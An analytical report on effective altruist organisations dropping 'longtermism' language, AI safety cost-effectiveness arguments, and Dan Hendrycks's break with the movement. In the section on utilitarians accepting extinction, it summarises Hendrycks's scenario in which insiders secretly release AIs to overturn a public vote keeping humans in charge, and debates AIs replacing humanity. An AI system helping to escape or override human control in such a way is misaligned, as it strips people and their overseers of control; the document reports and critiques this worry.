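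David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed out that nobody knew whether the new language was better public relations. His organization's earlier message tests weren't designed to answer that question, and the pilot studies in which longtermism did badly came later. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out a public relations motive, since an organization can act on a hunch about its image. Stephen Clare suggested a different replacement, "caring for future generations", which sounded warm and still expressed concern for the long term.

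Arepo doubted that much had shifted. Returning to the objection raised under Zabel's memo, Arepo thought the earlier practice had been *more* dishonest, because the people warning of imminent death cared far less about disasters that left survivors. On this view, an organization that sincerely adopted the language of catastrophic risk would be correcting a deception.

"Almost entirely" is too strong for Open Philanthropy, because Zabel had circulated her argument before FTX collapsed. It is also too strong for Giving What We Can if Townsend's account is accurate. Barnes's guess fits the Longtermism Fund better, because the fund's grants barely changed, the handover did not require a new name, and Longview continued to pursue longtermist aims in private. But a fundraiser who has two good reasons and mentions only one isn't deceiving anybody if that reason is good enough by itself. Barnes saw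 this too, and when he asked Vanessa whether an impartial altruist with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by giving to AI safety than to global health or animals, she said yes.

### The value of AI safety to people alive now

Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed argument on Vanessa's side, though they address governments rather than donors. Their $400 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, even with a life valued at $7 million, the lowest official figure. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. With the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

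A donor faces a harder comparison, because she can save a life for far less than $7 million. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a Forum essay, argued that people can make preventing existential catastrophes a top priority without longtermism. Thornley disagreed in the comments. He wrote that, on the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations, reducing existential risk saves a present person's life for about $9,000, while malaria prevention would save about two people for the same money. He concluded that the case for prioritizing existential risk does depend on concern for future people.

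Thornley's comment is compatible with a paper he had co-written, which argues that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism. A project that saves lives at $9,000 each is a bargain for the US government, but a donor could do better by saving lives through malaria charities at $4,500 each.

Another commenter thought Thornley's figure was far too high. Suppose an AI safety effort as large as the Manhattan Project, which cost $26 billion in today's money, reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, at $325 each, which is far less than any malaria charity spends to save a life.

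The general formula is

cost per life = *C* ÷ (*r* × *N*),

where *C* is the cost, *r* is the reduction in the probability of the catastrophe and *N* is the number of people it would kill. The commenter's example fixes *C* at $26 billion and *N* at eight billion, so everything depends on *r*.

| Reduction in risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million | $325 |
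| 0.1 | 8 million | $3,250 |
| about 0.07 | 5.8 million | $4,500 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $32,500 |

The project is as cost-effective as malaria prevention if it reduces existential risk by about 0.07 percentage points, and more cost-effective if the reduction is larger. The commenter wrote of reducing existential risk by "a mere 1%", which could mean one percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk. If he meant a hundredth, the result depends on how large the risk is. With a 10% risk, the reduction is 0.1 points and AI safety is still more cost-effective. With a 5% risk, the reduction is 0.05 points, saving a life costs $6,500, and malaria prevention is more cost-effective.

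The same formula seems to explain Thornley's number. If a catastrophe would kill all nine billion people in the world, spending $400 billion to reduce its risk by 0.5 points comes to about $8,900 per life saved. If it would kill only five billion, the minimum in Shulman and Thornley's definition, the cost would be $16,000. With their cautious estimate of 0.1 points and nine billion deaths, it would be about $44,000. Thornley and his critic disagree mainly about how much each dollar reduces the risk, because the Manhattan Project example assumes roughly 30 times as much reduction per dollar.

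Thornley's average is also weak evidence about AI safety in particular. Most of the $400 billion would go to biosecurity, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. If that $10 billion reduced the risk by about 0.025 percentage points, it would match malaria prevention in cost per life saved. That is a twentieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from the whole programme. Someone who accepts their total and thinks AI is one of the larger dangers could easily believe that AI spending would achieve this, but Shulman and Thornley don't give a separate estimate for AI.

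Nobody can measure *r*. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Even this modest-sounding figure is a guess that no trial or historical record can test. When *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* called the estimate "pretty vibes-based", Thornley replied that every calculation of this kind has to be "a little vibes-based". Malaria charities can at least use trials to measure how many deaths bed nets prevent. The figures of $325 and $32,500 reflect different opinions about AI safety research, so neither can show that a donor who ignores the far future should prefer it.

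Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project, a group that studies how to improve powerful institutions, thought this uncertainty had misled people into assuming that global health is the best way to help the living. GiveWell chose global health from among causes with strong evidence. According to Moss, donors willing to act on uncertain expected values will find catastrophe prevention "tough to beat", even over ten years. But his group's rough calculations left out animals, and helping them may be a stronger alternative to catastrophe prevention than global health is. Thornley estimated that the $9,000 that saves one human life could instead reduce the suffering of 12.6 million shrimp. Barnes also suspected that helping farmed animals did more for the current generation than AI safety, although he had not calculated this.

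Other ways of counting present people's interests favour AI safety more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Barnes that if things go well, advanced AI could make the lives of people now alive more than a thousand times better, for example through immortality and much greater intelligence. Losing that future would then be far worse than losing the remaining decades of an ordinary life. But he noted that on a narrower view of what matters to present people, hastening AI might do more good than making it safer. MacAskill had similarly warned about recruits who join for their own sake.

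Most people who give less weight to the future discount it, as economists do, rather than ignoring it altogether. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a government that discounts future welfare by 3% a year, so that a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today. Even with a 1% chance of doom, near the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, this government would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid existential risk, which is a large sacrifice for a government that isn't longtermist. But the model assumes that the spending removes the danger entirely. It therefore estimates the value of safety but not how much safety a given budget can buy, which is the subject of the dispute over $325 and $9,000.

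People who aren't impartial may never compare AI safety with malaria nets. Vanessa pointed out that whatever group someone favours, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone will kill most of that group. Most of the officials, researchers and voters that AI safety organizations want to reach aren't impartial, and this argument works for them without longtermism as long as they believe the danger is real.

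They may still leave the work to others. Shulman and Thornley call this a collective action problem, because almost everyone would benefit from a safer world but hardly anyone would gain enough personally to devote a career to making it safer. They think longtermists are well suited to make that sacrifice. Similarly, one reader of *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* doubted that Open Philanthropy's AI and biosecurity programmes would exist without earlier writing about longtermism. The essay's author agreed that it had motivated many people, but estimated a 10% to 40% chance that it had also driven off a number of capable, less philosophical recruits.

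### Where the priorities still differ

Longtermists and non-longtermists can both support AI safety but rank projects differently. In the discussion of *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, the author agreed with Max Nadeau that people don't need longtermism to support work on catastrophic risks, but that it clearly affects how funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between existential risks and lesser catastrophes. One commenter expected the two groups' priorities to diverge further. The commenter argued that there are currently cheap ways to reduce existential risk that governments should pay for in their own citizens' interest, and that once governments do so, perhaps within a few decades, longtermists will have to concentrate on projects that only they value.

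Barnes's first example compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. Out of eight billion people, the second kills 80 million more. Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive at the time will think it about 1% worse, but a longtermist who expects the survivors of the first to rebuild will think it incomparably worse, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

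Most people start closer to the first view. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which only 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also told respondents to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. A fund that stops talking about the long-term future may therefore attract donors who see little special about extinction.

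Nuclear weapons are the clearest practical case. A full-scale nuclear war is much more likely than one from which humanity never recovers, so preventing nuclear war is a better way to save lives soon than to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley think a strong longtermist government with a fixed budget would move some money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics. They expect this to make little difference to existential risk, because the best projects on AI and pandemics would already have funding. A nuclear war could also leave humanity more exposed to other dangers. The Emerging Challenges Fund's nuclear share rose from 9% to 16% after the renaming, as one would expect if the fund had begun to focus less on extinction, but a single $210,000 grant accounts for the whole increase. The recipient, the Council on Strategic Risks, had already received $15,000 from the Longtermism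 Fund.

Some longtermists doubt that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is so great. Under Barnes's post, a commenter called titotal argued that a virus that kills half of humanity is far easier to imagine than one that reaches every bunker and remote village. Pablo, the wiki editor, answered that a few thousand survivors would remain vulnerable for a long time, so a disaster could destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone at once. Arepo thought effective altruists were much too confident that a collapsed civilization would recover and eventually settle other planets. If Arepo is right, longtermists also have strong reason to prevent catastrophes that leave many survivors, and the two views differ less.

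Barnes's second example concerned the quality of the future if humanity survives. Suppose that preventing extinction leads to a mediocre future that achieves 1% of what humanity could. Improving it from 1% to 100% would then be worth 99 times as much as preventing extinction. Such work on "better futures" has no obvious place in a fund that exists to reduce catastrophic risks. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* concedes that longtermism is most likely to be necessary for this work, but suggests that much of the practical advice, such as strengthening institutions and preventing anyone from gaining too much power, will probably appeal to other people too.

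Longview's stated priorities moved in the direction that worried Barnes. By the time of its 2024 report, its core areas were AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Institutions for future generations had left the list, and Longview still funded global priorities research but no longer as a core area. But work to prevent extinction overlooks what happens afterwards, just as work to prevent other catastrophes does. Vasco Grilo, another Forum user, told Barnes in January 2026 that humanity could survive a dangerous period and then die out soon afterwards, or never achieve much. A fund devoted purely to existential risk would neglect work to improve the future if humanity survives, whether or not the fund called itself longtermist.

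The third example was a future that contains more suffering than happiness. If factory farming continues indefinitely, or if advanced technology creates suffering on a much larger scale, saving humanity from extinction could make the world worse. Because of this possibility, some longtermists prioritize preventing the worst futures over preventing extinction. They might still work on AI, but they would ask first whether a project makes a terrible future less likely, and only then whether it helps humanity survive.

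The same concern can also make longtermism essential to the case for AI safety. One commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* described a view, fairly common among effective altruists, that farmed and wild animals suffer so much that the near future is bad overall, while the distant future could be wonderful. For someone who believes this, the number of human lives saved per dollar isn't enough to show that preventing extinction is good, and if not for the distant future, they would have reason to welcome extinction.

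## The Center for AI Safety's break with effective altruism

Open Philanthropy and Longview dropped the word "longtermism" but kept longtermist reasons for at least some of their work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went further by denying that he is an effective altruist. In September 2026 he argued that the moral theory he associates with the movement could lead people at AI companies to gamble with human survival.

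### The center's early donors

Hendrycks founded the center, a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. By the end of 2023, two funders with close ties to effective altruism had given it about $19 million.

The first was FTX, which transferred at least $6.5 million to the center between May and September 2022. On 25 October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a Delaware court for a subpoena to get information about the payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The estate was already recovering money from other nonprofits, so the center had reason to expect a demand for repayment, especially of anything it had received in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. But in this motion the estate requested only information. Bloomberg Law published its report the day the motion was filed,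 so it doesn't cover how the court ruled or whether the center ever repaid anything.

The second funder was Open Philanthropy. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a recommended grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, the month FTX failed. It gave another $1.43 million for a philosophy fellowship and for prizes at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists about $4.03 million more in April 2023. The last of these grants, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023*, provided $1.87 million, enough to run the center for roughly a year. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support. The exit grant came in the same month as the FTX motion and Politico's story about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, but nothing shows that either caused the exit.

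### The one-sentence statement

In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that said keeping AI from causing human extinction should be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers on a similar scale. More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it, according to TIME.

The sentence doesn't mention future generations or humanity's potential. Someone who cares only about people alive now can agree with it, because extinction would kill all of them. It also makes a weaker claim than many effective altruists would, since it calls AI *a* global priority without ranking it above malaria or factory farming. Thornley had argued that the far future matters mainly as a reason for ranking AI above other causes, so the center could leave it out.

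The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made the statement easier to accept. Governments already spend money to prevent both, and they don't justify the spending by appealing to people who may live in a million years. Anyone who believed that AI posed a comparable risk could support work to reduce it without adopting a new moral theory. A strong longtermist would want to separate extinction from pandemics and nuclear wars, most of which would leave survivors, but the statement puts them side by side.

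The sentence contained no evidence that AI could kill everyone, but the standing of its signatories partly made up for this. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A warning from these people was hard to dismiss as a worry peculiar to Oxford philosophers. However, their signatures didn't show how likely they thought extinction was, or what they wanted governments to do about it.

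The statement doesn't reveal its signatories' moral views either. A strong longtermist could sign it as readily as someone indifferent to future generations, and Open Philanthropy was partly funding the center at the time. The statement followed the advice Nanda and Alexander had given in 2022, to begin with the danger. On its own, it is poor evidence that anyone at the center had rejected longtermism.

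### Hendrycks's denials

Hendrycks began publicly distancing himself from the movement that summer. In *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, a profile for the *Boston Globe*, Scharfenberg (2023) described him as "an evangelical turned computer scientist". Hendrycks had encountered effective altruism as a first-year student, and he credited 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, with steering him towards AI safety. But he told the *Globe* that he was not an advocate for effective altruism. In June 2024 he also told Bloomberg that he did not belong to the movement.

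A critic writing online found this hard to believe. The critic wrote that effective altruism had influenced Hendrycks since his first year at university and that he had gone through the 80,000 Hours programme. He also worried about human extinction, had started a safety nonprofit when he could have joined a startup, and had taken $13 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX, though the known grants add up to more than that. The critic added that the founders of the Future of Life Institute had made similar denials.

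Two of these points are weak. Anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason to worry about extinction and to found a nonprofit to prevent it, as Vanessa's case showed. The influence and the money are stronger evidence, but they don't establish membership. One person replied that he too had accepted money from effective altruist organizations and attended the movement's conferences without being an effective altruist. Another pointed out that many people who hate the movement would take its money if offered. Effective altruism has no membership list or required creed, so using the name is partly a choice of social identity.

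The defenders conceded that Hendrycks had an incentive to disown the effective altruist label. One guessed that the label does nothing for the career of an established AI safety researcher, so anyone with real reservations would drop it. Hendrycks also had political reasons. In 2024 the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety rules on developers of the most powerful AI models, and the bill's opponents emphasized the money that Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz had put into AI safety.

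Hendrycks's reply is better evidence than the interviews because he gave reasons. He said he had found the effective altruists working on AI risk around San Francisco "intellectually dissatisfying" since he started his doctorate. In his view, they theorized about AI systems when they should have run experiments, and they deferred too much to one another. He said they had long been "the only game in town on AI risk", but he hoped that AI safety would outgrow them.

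A committed effective altruist could share those complaints about the community. One respondent did, and thought Hendrycks had mistaken a single unrepresentative circle for the whole movement. Hendrycks also gave a moral reason, saying that he was not a strong longtermist and that he gave weight to what people deserve and to the special obligations they have to their own families or communities. He may have been a longtermist in the weaker sense, as one commenter suggested, but he already disagreed about what matters, not only about how to describe it.

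### The argument that utilitarians might accept human extinction

Hendrycks developed this disagreement in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay dated 9 September. He is editor-in-chief of the magazine, and the center pays for it, as AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks* states. His target is total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing. The argument runs roughly like this:

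1. Total utilitarianism counts the wellbeing of every sentient being equally, whatever its species.
2. AIs may be sentient, or may become so.
3. Sentient AIs could greatly outnumber humans, feel more intense pleasure and get more of it from each watt of power.
4. The largest sum of wellbeing might therefore come from giving AIs the resources that humans need, or from replacing humans altogether.
5. People who accept this theory, or lean towards it, have a lot of influence at AI companies.
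6. They may one day have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of an enormous population of happy AIs.

Hendrycks concludes that some of them would risk human extinction, even if none of them wants it.

The first four steps are a familiar problem for utilitarians. A "utility monster" is a being that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that, according to utilitarianism, it ought to get everything. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on what governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, and Nick Bostrom have discussed AIs of this kind, which they call "super-beneficiaries". They wrote that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world full of super-beneficiaries than in one full of "life as we know it". They also described a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%.

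Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, which is a little unfair, since a ten-thousandth of the Milky Way would still contain millions of stars. He argues more convincingly that nobody can guarantee the compromise. He thinks that if its supporters had to choose between humans and AIs, they would almost certainly choose the AIs.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* seems to support delay, since it argues that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of millions of years to make extinction slightly less likely. But that calculation treats extinction as the loss of everything. If the AIs that replaced humanity were happy, most of the value would survive, and the case for delay would be much weaker. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a utilitarian case for delay needs some further assumption, such as that AIs won't be conscious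 in a way that matters or that misaligned ones would cause immense suffering.

The evidence for the fifth step is thinner. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AIs will be morally better than humans. Critch estimates that another 5% believe AI will be fitter to survive and that humans should accept this. Hendrycks associates the second group with "accelerationists", who want to maximize intelligence or energy use, and considers utilitarians more dangerous because their view sounds kind. Both figures are one person's estimates, and someone can believe that AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian. Hendrycks also lists a marriage, a former marriage and a house share that connect senior Anthropic staff to founders of effective altruist organizations,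 but these ties don't show what any of those people would do.

In the sixth step, Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians might see the vote as "lock-in", a permanent loss of nearly all the wellbeing the universe could hold, and secretly release AIs able to overturn it. He quotes Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian writer who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", though Adelstein was arguing publicly for a handover, not planning a secret release. Hendrycks also quotes Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with a single dictator's rule, not with democracy. Davidson's comparison therefore supports the scenario only indirectly.

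His remedy is for the US public to regard utilitarian influence in the AI industry as a "severe insider threat". He thinks the government might block utilitarians' influence on AI research once AI can do most of it, because companies will then depend less on particular employees.

### Human extinction and existential risk

Hendrycks also writes in the essay that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research group at Oxford, sometimes distinguished "x-risk" from "hx-risk". X-risk meant threats to "earth-originating intelligent life", which includes AIs as well as humans, while hx-risk meant threats to humans in particular. A threat could count as one and not the other if x-risk also includes the permanent loss of that life's potential, as it did in Bostrom's original definition.

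| Outcome | Existential catastrophe for Earth-originating intelligent life? | Existential catastrophe for humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and AIs all perish | Yes | Yes |
| Humans die out and AIs without feelings take over | Yes, if only wellbeing matters | Yes |
| Humans die out and happy AIs settle the galaxy | No | Yes |
| Humans survive but permanently rule out digital minds and space settlement | Arguably yes | No |

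The terms lead to opposite conclusions in the last two rows. Someone who promises to reduce existential risk could, in principle, welcome the third outcome and oppose the fourth, though most listeners would expect them to do the reverse.

Some definitions avoid this gap. The 2022 American law limits existential risk to human extinction, and Ord writes of *humanity's* potential, although someone could stretch "humanity" to include its digital descendants. Many people who use the phrase "existential risk" have surely never thought about AI successors. But Nanda and Alexander recommended it in 2022 as a way to avoid moral philosophy, and if Hendrycks is right, it can imply a disputed moral view of its own, and a less obvious one than "longtermism" does. The center's 2023 statement used the word "extinction", which is harder to misread.

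### Replies from effective altruists

*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the essay to the people it criticized. The poster didn't accept its conclusions but thought that effective altruists needed an answer ready, and that the essay was fairer than most attacks because Hendrycks had stated which assumptions he objected to.

Commenters raised several objections. One thought readers would conclude that effective altruists are generally happy for humans to die out, when the movement is "almost obsessively" worried about extinction. A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in control, because AIs may not be capable of wellbeing, may suffer more than they enjoy, or may build a worse future than humans would. These reasons answer the charge that utilitarians must favour replacement, but not Hendrycks's deeper worry, because none of them would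 apply for somebody convinced that AIs were happy and wise.

The same commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusion. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied about slavery, and they were wrong. The complaint is reasonable because the essay relies heavily on how repugnant most people would find replacement and hardly discusses whether impartiality is true. But the comparison is weaker than it could be because abolition required slave owners to give up a privilege, while replacement would require everyone to die.

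Another commenter argued that even people who want happy AI successors have no reason to rush. An AI whose goals went wrong would pursue those goals and might produce no wellbeing for anyone. People who want happy successors therefore need AI safety research as much as Hendrycks does, and might reasonably hope to get flourishing AIs without wiping out humanity. Someone replied that an AI could ignore its makers' intentions and still flourish, so a safety failure wouldn't necessarily be a failure by utilitarian standards.

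### Eigenism

Hendrycks proposed a replacement for utilitarianism three months before the essay. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the idea that a person's identity is a pattern of memories, relationships and traits, parts of which other people also carry. A spouse carries a lot of it and a stranger very little. An agent should then judge an outcome by

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*,

where *w* is the wellbeing of each being affected and *c*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the agent's pattern that being carries. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it at 1 for every sentient creature. Hendrycks wants something in between, and when several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they split the credit for it.

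A community also has a pattern, made up of its laws, history and relationships, and Hendrycks thinks officials should judge policies by it. He uses this idea to argue against replacing humans with AIs. Suppose 90% of a community's pattern exists only in its human members, each with a wellbeing of 10, and the other 10% is generic knowledge any AI would share. With humans alone, *S* is 10. If AIs with a wellbeing of 1 each replaced them, *S* would fall to 0.1, whether there were a thousand AIs or a hundred trillion, because they would be splitting the same 10%. A total utilitarian would add up all the AIs' wellbeing, and so would favor replacement if there were enough of them.

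The formula protects humans better against numerous AIs than against very happy ones. In the same example, replacement would be the better outcome if the AIs had a wellbeing above 100. Hendrycks could answer that AIs alien to the community would share far less than 10% of its pattern. That would raise the threshold, but it wouldn't remove it unless they shared nothing at all, and in the essay he worries specifically about AIs with an extraordinary capacity for pleasure.

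Adelstein, whom Hendrycks would later quote as a warning, raised more objections in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He argued that if two people are otherwise identical, Eigenism gives you more reason to care about the one who shares your favourite colour. He said it also implies that you should save a stranger's child over your own if the stranger's child resembles you more. And because it splits the credit among copies, he argued, making a million more copies of a man being tortured would hardly matter.

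Adelstein also noticed that the theory behaves like an average. If everyone alive were miserable, adding many slightly less miserable people would count as an improvement, because they would take over part of the weight given to everyone else. The same feature stops a trillion barely happy AIs from outweighing humanity, so Hendrycks can't easily avoid the first result without losing the second.

The rough weights in the paper's appendix drew the most ridicule. Adelstein reads them as implying that you matter about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. A commenter on the Forum calculated that the family dog gets around 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined, and asked whether the theory justifies sexism and racism. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and says that shared race gives "negligible" reasons for concern. Adelstein replies that it should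 give none. These are serious problems for a theory that Hendrycks recommends because it tracks common sense.

None of this is a defense of total utilitarianism. A person can reject Eigenism and still refuse to hand the world to happier AIs, for example because they believe humans have a right not to be replaced.

### A disagreement about ends

Open Philanthropy's staff and their critics on the Forum mostly argued about how to describe an aim they shared. Hendrycks rejects the aim itself, at least in the form that total utilitarians give it, so renaming it would not settle his disagreement. If contented AIs outlived humanity, Hendrycks would call it the worst thing that ever happened, even though a total utilitarian might call it a success.

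The two views also lead to different decisions. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks wants to restrict AIs' autonomy until they have built roles and relationships in human society, whereas a utilitarian who trusted the AIs' judgement might want to free them sooner. He also rejects strong longtermism, because a pattern degrades as it passes from one carrier to the next, so people in the distant future automatically get less weight, however many there are.

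Still, Hendrycks had reasons to make his argument publicly. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported two weeks after his essay that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". An AI safety group that also attacked the movement might hope for a better hearing in Washington. But Hendrycks had written about special obligations two years before the essay, and Eigenism's implications about dogs and foreigners make it an unlikely choice for winning public support. His magazine has also continued to criticize the movement. In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) called for "humanists" to take the lead.

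This is stronger evidence of a real separation than Open Philanthropy's and Longview's name changes, but it isn't strong evidence that the FTX collapse caused the separation. By his own account, Hendrycks was dissatisfied with the effective altruists around him from the start of his doctorate, well before the collapse. His beliefs may have changed less than how openly he disagreed.

### Research and money after 2023

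The center's technical research shows no comparable break. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has collected press coverage of research on defeating chatbots' safety controls (July 2023), reading and controlling what happens inside AI systems (October 2023) and removing dangerous knowledge from them (March 2024). A utilitarian who feared losing control of AI could have done all of this research. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* likewise presents Hendrycks as a researcher concerned with bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear war.

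The center's policy work grew, but it began while effective altruist money was still arriving. Open Philanthropy described the center's work as research and field-building in November 2022, and had added "advocacy" to the description by April 2023. In 2023 Hendrycks became safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, for $1 a year and no equity. He told TIME that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor, and that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that killed most or all of humanity. Neither these views nor his later proposals for how states could deter one another from racing ahead depend on Eigenism.

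The center's funding changed more, though apparently not because it refused anyone's money. Open Philanthropy was still supporting the center when Hendrycks spoke to the *Globe* in July 2023, and announced an exit three months later. Jaan Tallinn then gave $1 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*, an entry that the database marks as needing attention. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* lists another $289,000 from him in 2025. The two gifts total about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy had provided. Tallinn had funded work on existential risk for years, so the center had not cut itself off from the movement's wider circle of funders.

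## 80,000 Hours, student groups and recruitment directly into AI safety

Hendrycks found AI safety through 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded. Many others took a similar route, from effective altruism to longtermism to AI safety. Zachary Robinson, then the new chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes the centre's introductory course in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024). The course still followed this order. Its first three weeks covered global health and animal welfare, the next three covered longtermism and the risks of AI, and the last few covered thinking for oneself.

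The newer route into AI safety starts with AI, often in a student reading group or an online course, and a recruit may get a job in the field without ever discussing global health or the far future.

### The case against starting with effective altruism

In *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* (August 2022), a co-founder of Microsoft's effective altruism chapter described a problem with the older route. The chapter's talks told employees that they could save lives by giving to charities with strong evidence behind them. The organizer imagined then telling the same audience that "real effective altruists think global poverty is just a rounding error". Some listeners might look the movement up later, find it full of people worried about AI, and feel duped. The organizer wanted a separate movement to prevent extinction that people could join out of concern for their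 own families.

Leaders of the movement privately had similar doubts. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a working group with Zabel, MacAskill, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours and four others. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports that six of the eight thought a significant share of the movement's outreach understated how much it was motivated by worry about existential risk, and that this was a problem. Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism or existential risk. Nearly all wanted a larger share of recruitment to be into particular causes rather than effective altruism, though nobody wanted to abolish the name.

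The update gives three reasons for the discussion, without ranking them: the FTX collapse, rapid progress in AI, and wider acceptance that AI might be dangerous. On average, the members rated the damage to effective altruism's brand at 4.5 out of 10, "meaningful but non-catastrophic". Open Philanthropy had begun shifting money towards recruitment for particular causes before the group met. One commenter, who had proposed the same thing before FTX failed, considered the scandal a minor influence compared with the growth of interest in AI.

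Robinson's career is a good argument for the older route. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, but Robinson didn't find the arguments compelling and couldn't see why his friend cared so much. He then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he liked the idea of helping others as much as he could. When he began to engage more with AI safety there, he at first saw it as a delusion of privileged "tech bros". He changed his mind after many hours talking to people who shared his values. Many of them were vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor, and he couldn't dismiss them as engineers looking to get rich. Robinson accepts that other people have the opposite experience, and care about a specific danger but lose interest when the philosophy comes up.

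### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. For years it justified this on its website by citing the number of future generations at stake, and it also offered advice on pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. Its web director, replying to the working group's update, said the organization was open about its longtermism but conceded that readers wouldn't learn much about it from the front page or the opening of the career guide.

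80,000 Hours also kept arguing for longtermism after others had stopped doing so publicly. In the discussion under *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed* (Young, 2024), Peter Wildeford wrote that many effective altruists had removed the phrase from their LinkedIn profiles and that "longtermism" now felt antiquated. Another commenter said the idea was dead as a public justification. A third noted that longtermism was still central to 80,000 Hours' advice on choosing a cause.

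On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gave three reasons. The first was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. The second was that there was a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed. The third was that 80,000 Hours could help more people use that chance, but didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

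80,000 Hours planned to stop publishing new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI, do little or no research into careers in other causes, and put less into building effective altruism. Older articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently. The job board would still list jobs in other areas but set a higher bar for including them. Staff would choose topics by how much covering them would help AI go better, so they could still write about risks such as AI-assisted bioweapons. They also went ahead with a book version of the general career guide.

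Bowerman's announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) presented nearly the same text to the general public. The Forum version says that staff are "still using EA values", while the public version refers to "our core values", which the principles of effective altruism have "deeply informed". 80,000 Hours toned down the label for outsiders but didn't hide the long-term reasoning from them. Both versions give its goal as doing the most good "over the long term", and only the public one lists "concern for future generations" among the ideas still worth using. Binksmith, a staff member, added that 80,000 Hours' definition of impact would continue to include non-human sentient beings.

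80,000 Hours changed its work but kept its name and stated values, whereas the Longtermism Fund changed its name and went on making much the same grants.

FTX is unlikely to have caused the move. A staff member said the organization had been discussing it for more than a year, so the discussion began only around early 2024. Zach Freitas-Groff, who worked full-time on AI and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, had noticed 80,000 Hours giving more prominence to factory farming and great-power war not long before. He welcomed this as part of a retreat from the all-in longtermism of the FTX years. If he was right, the scandal led 80,000 Hours to cover more causes, and forecasts of earlier AGI then led it to cover fewer.

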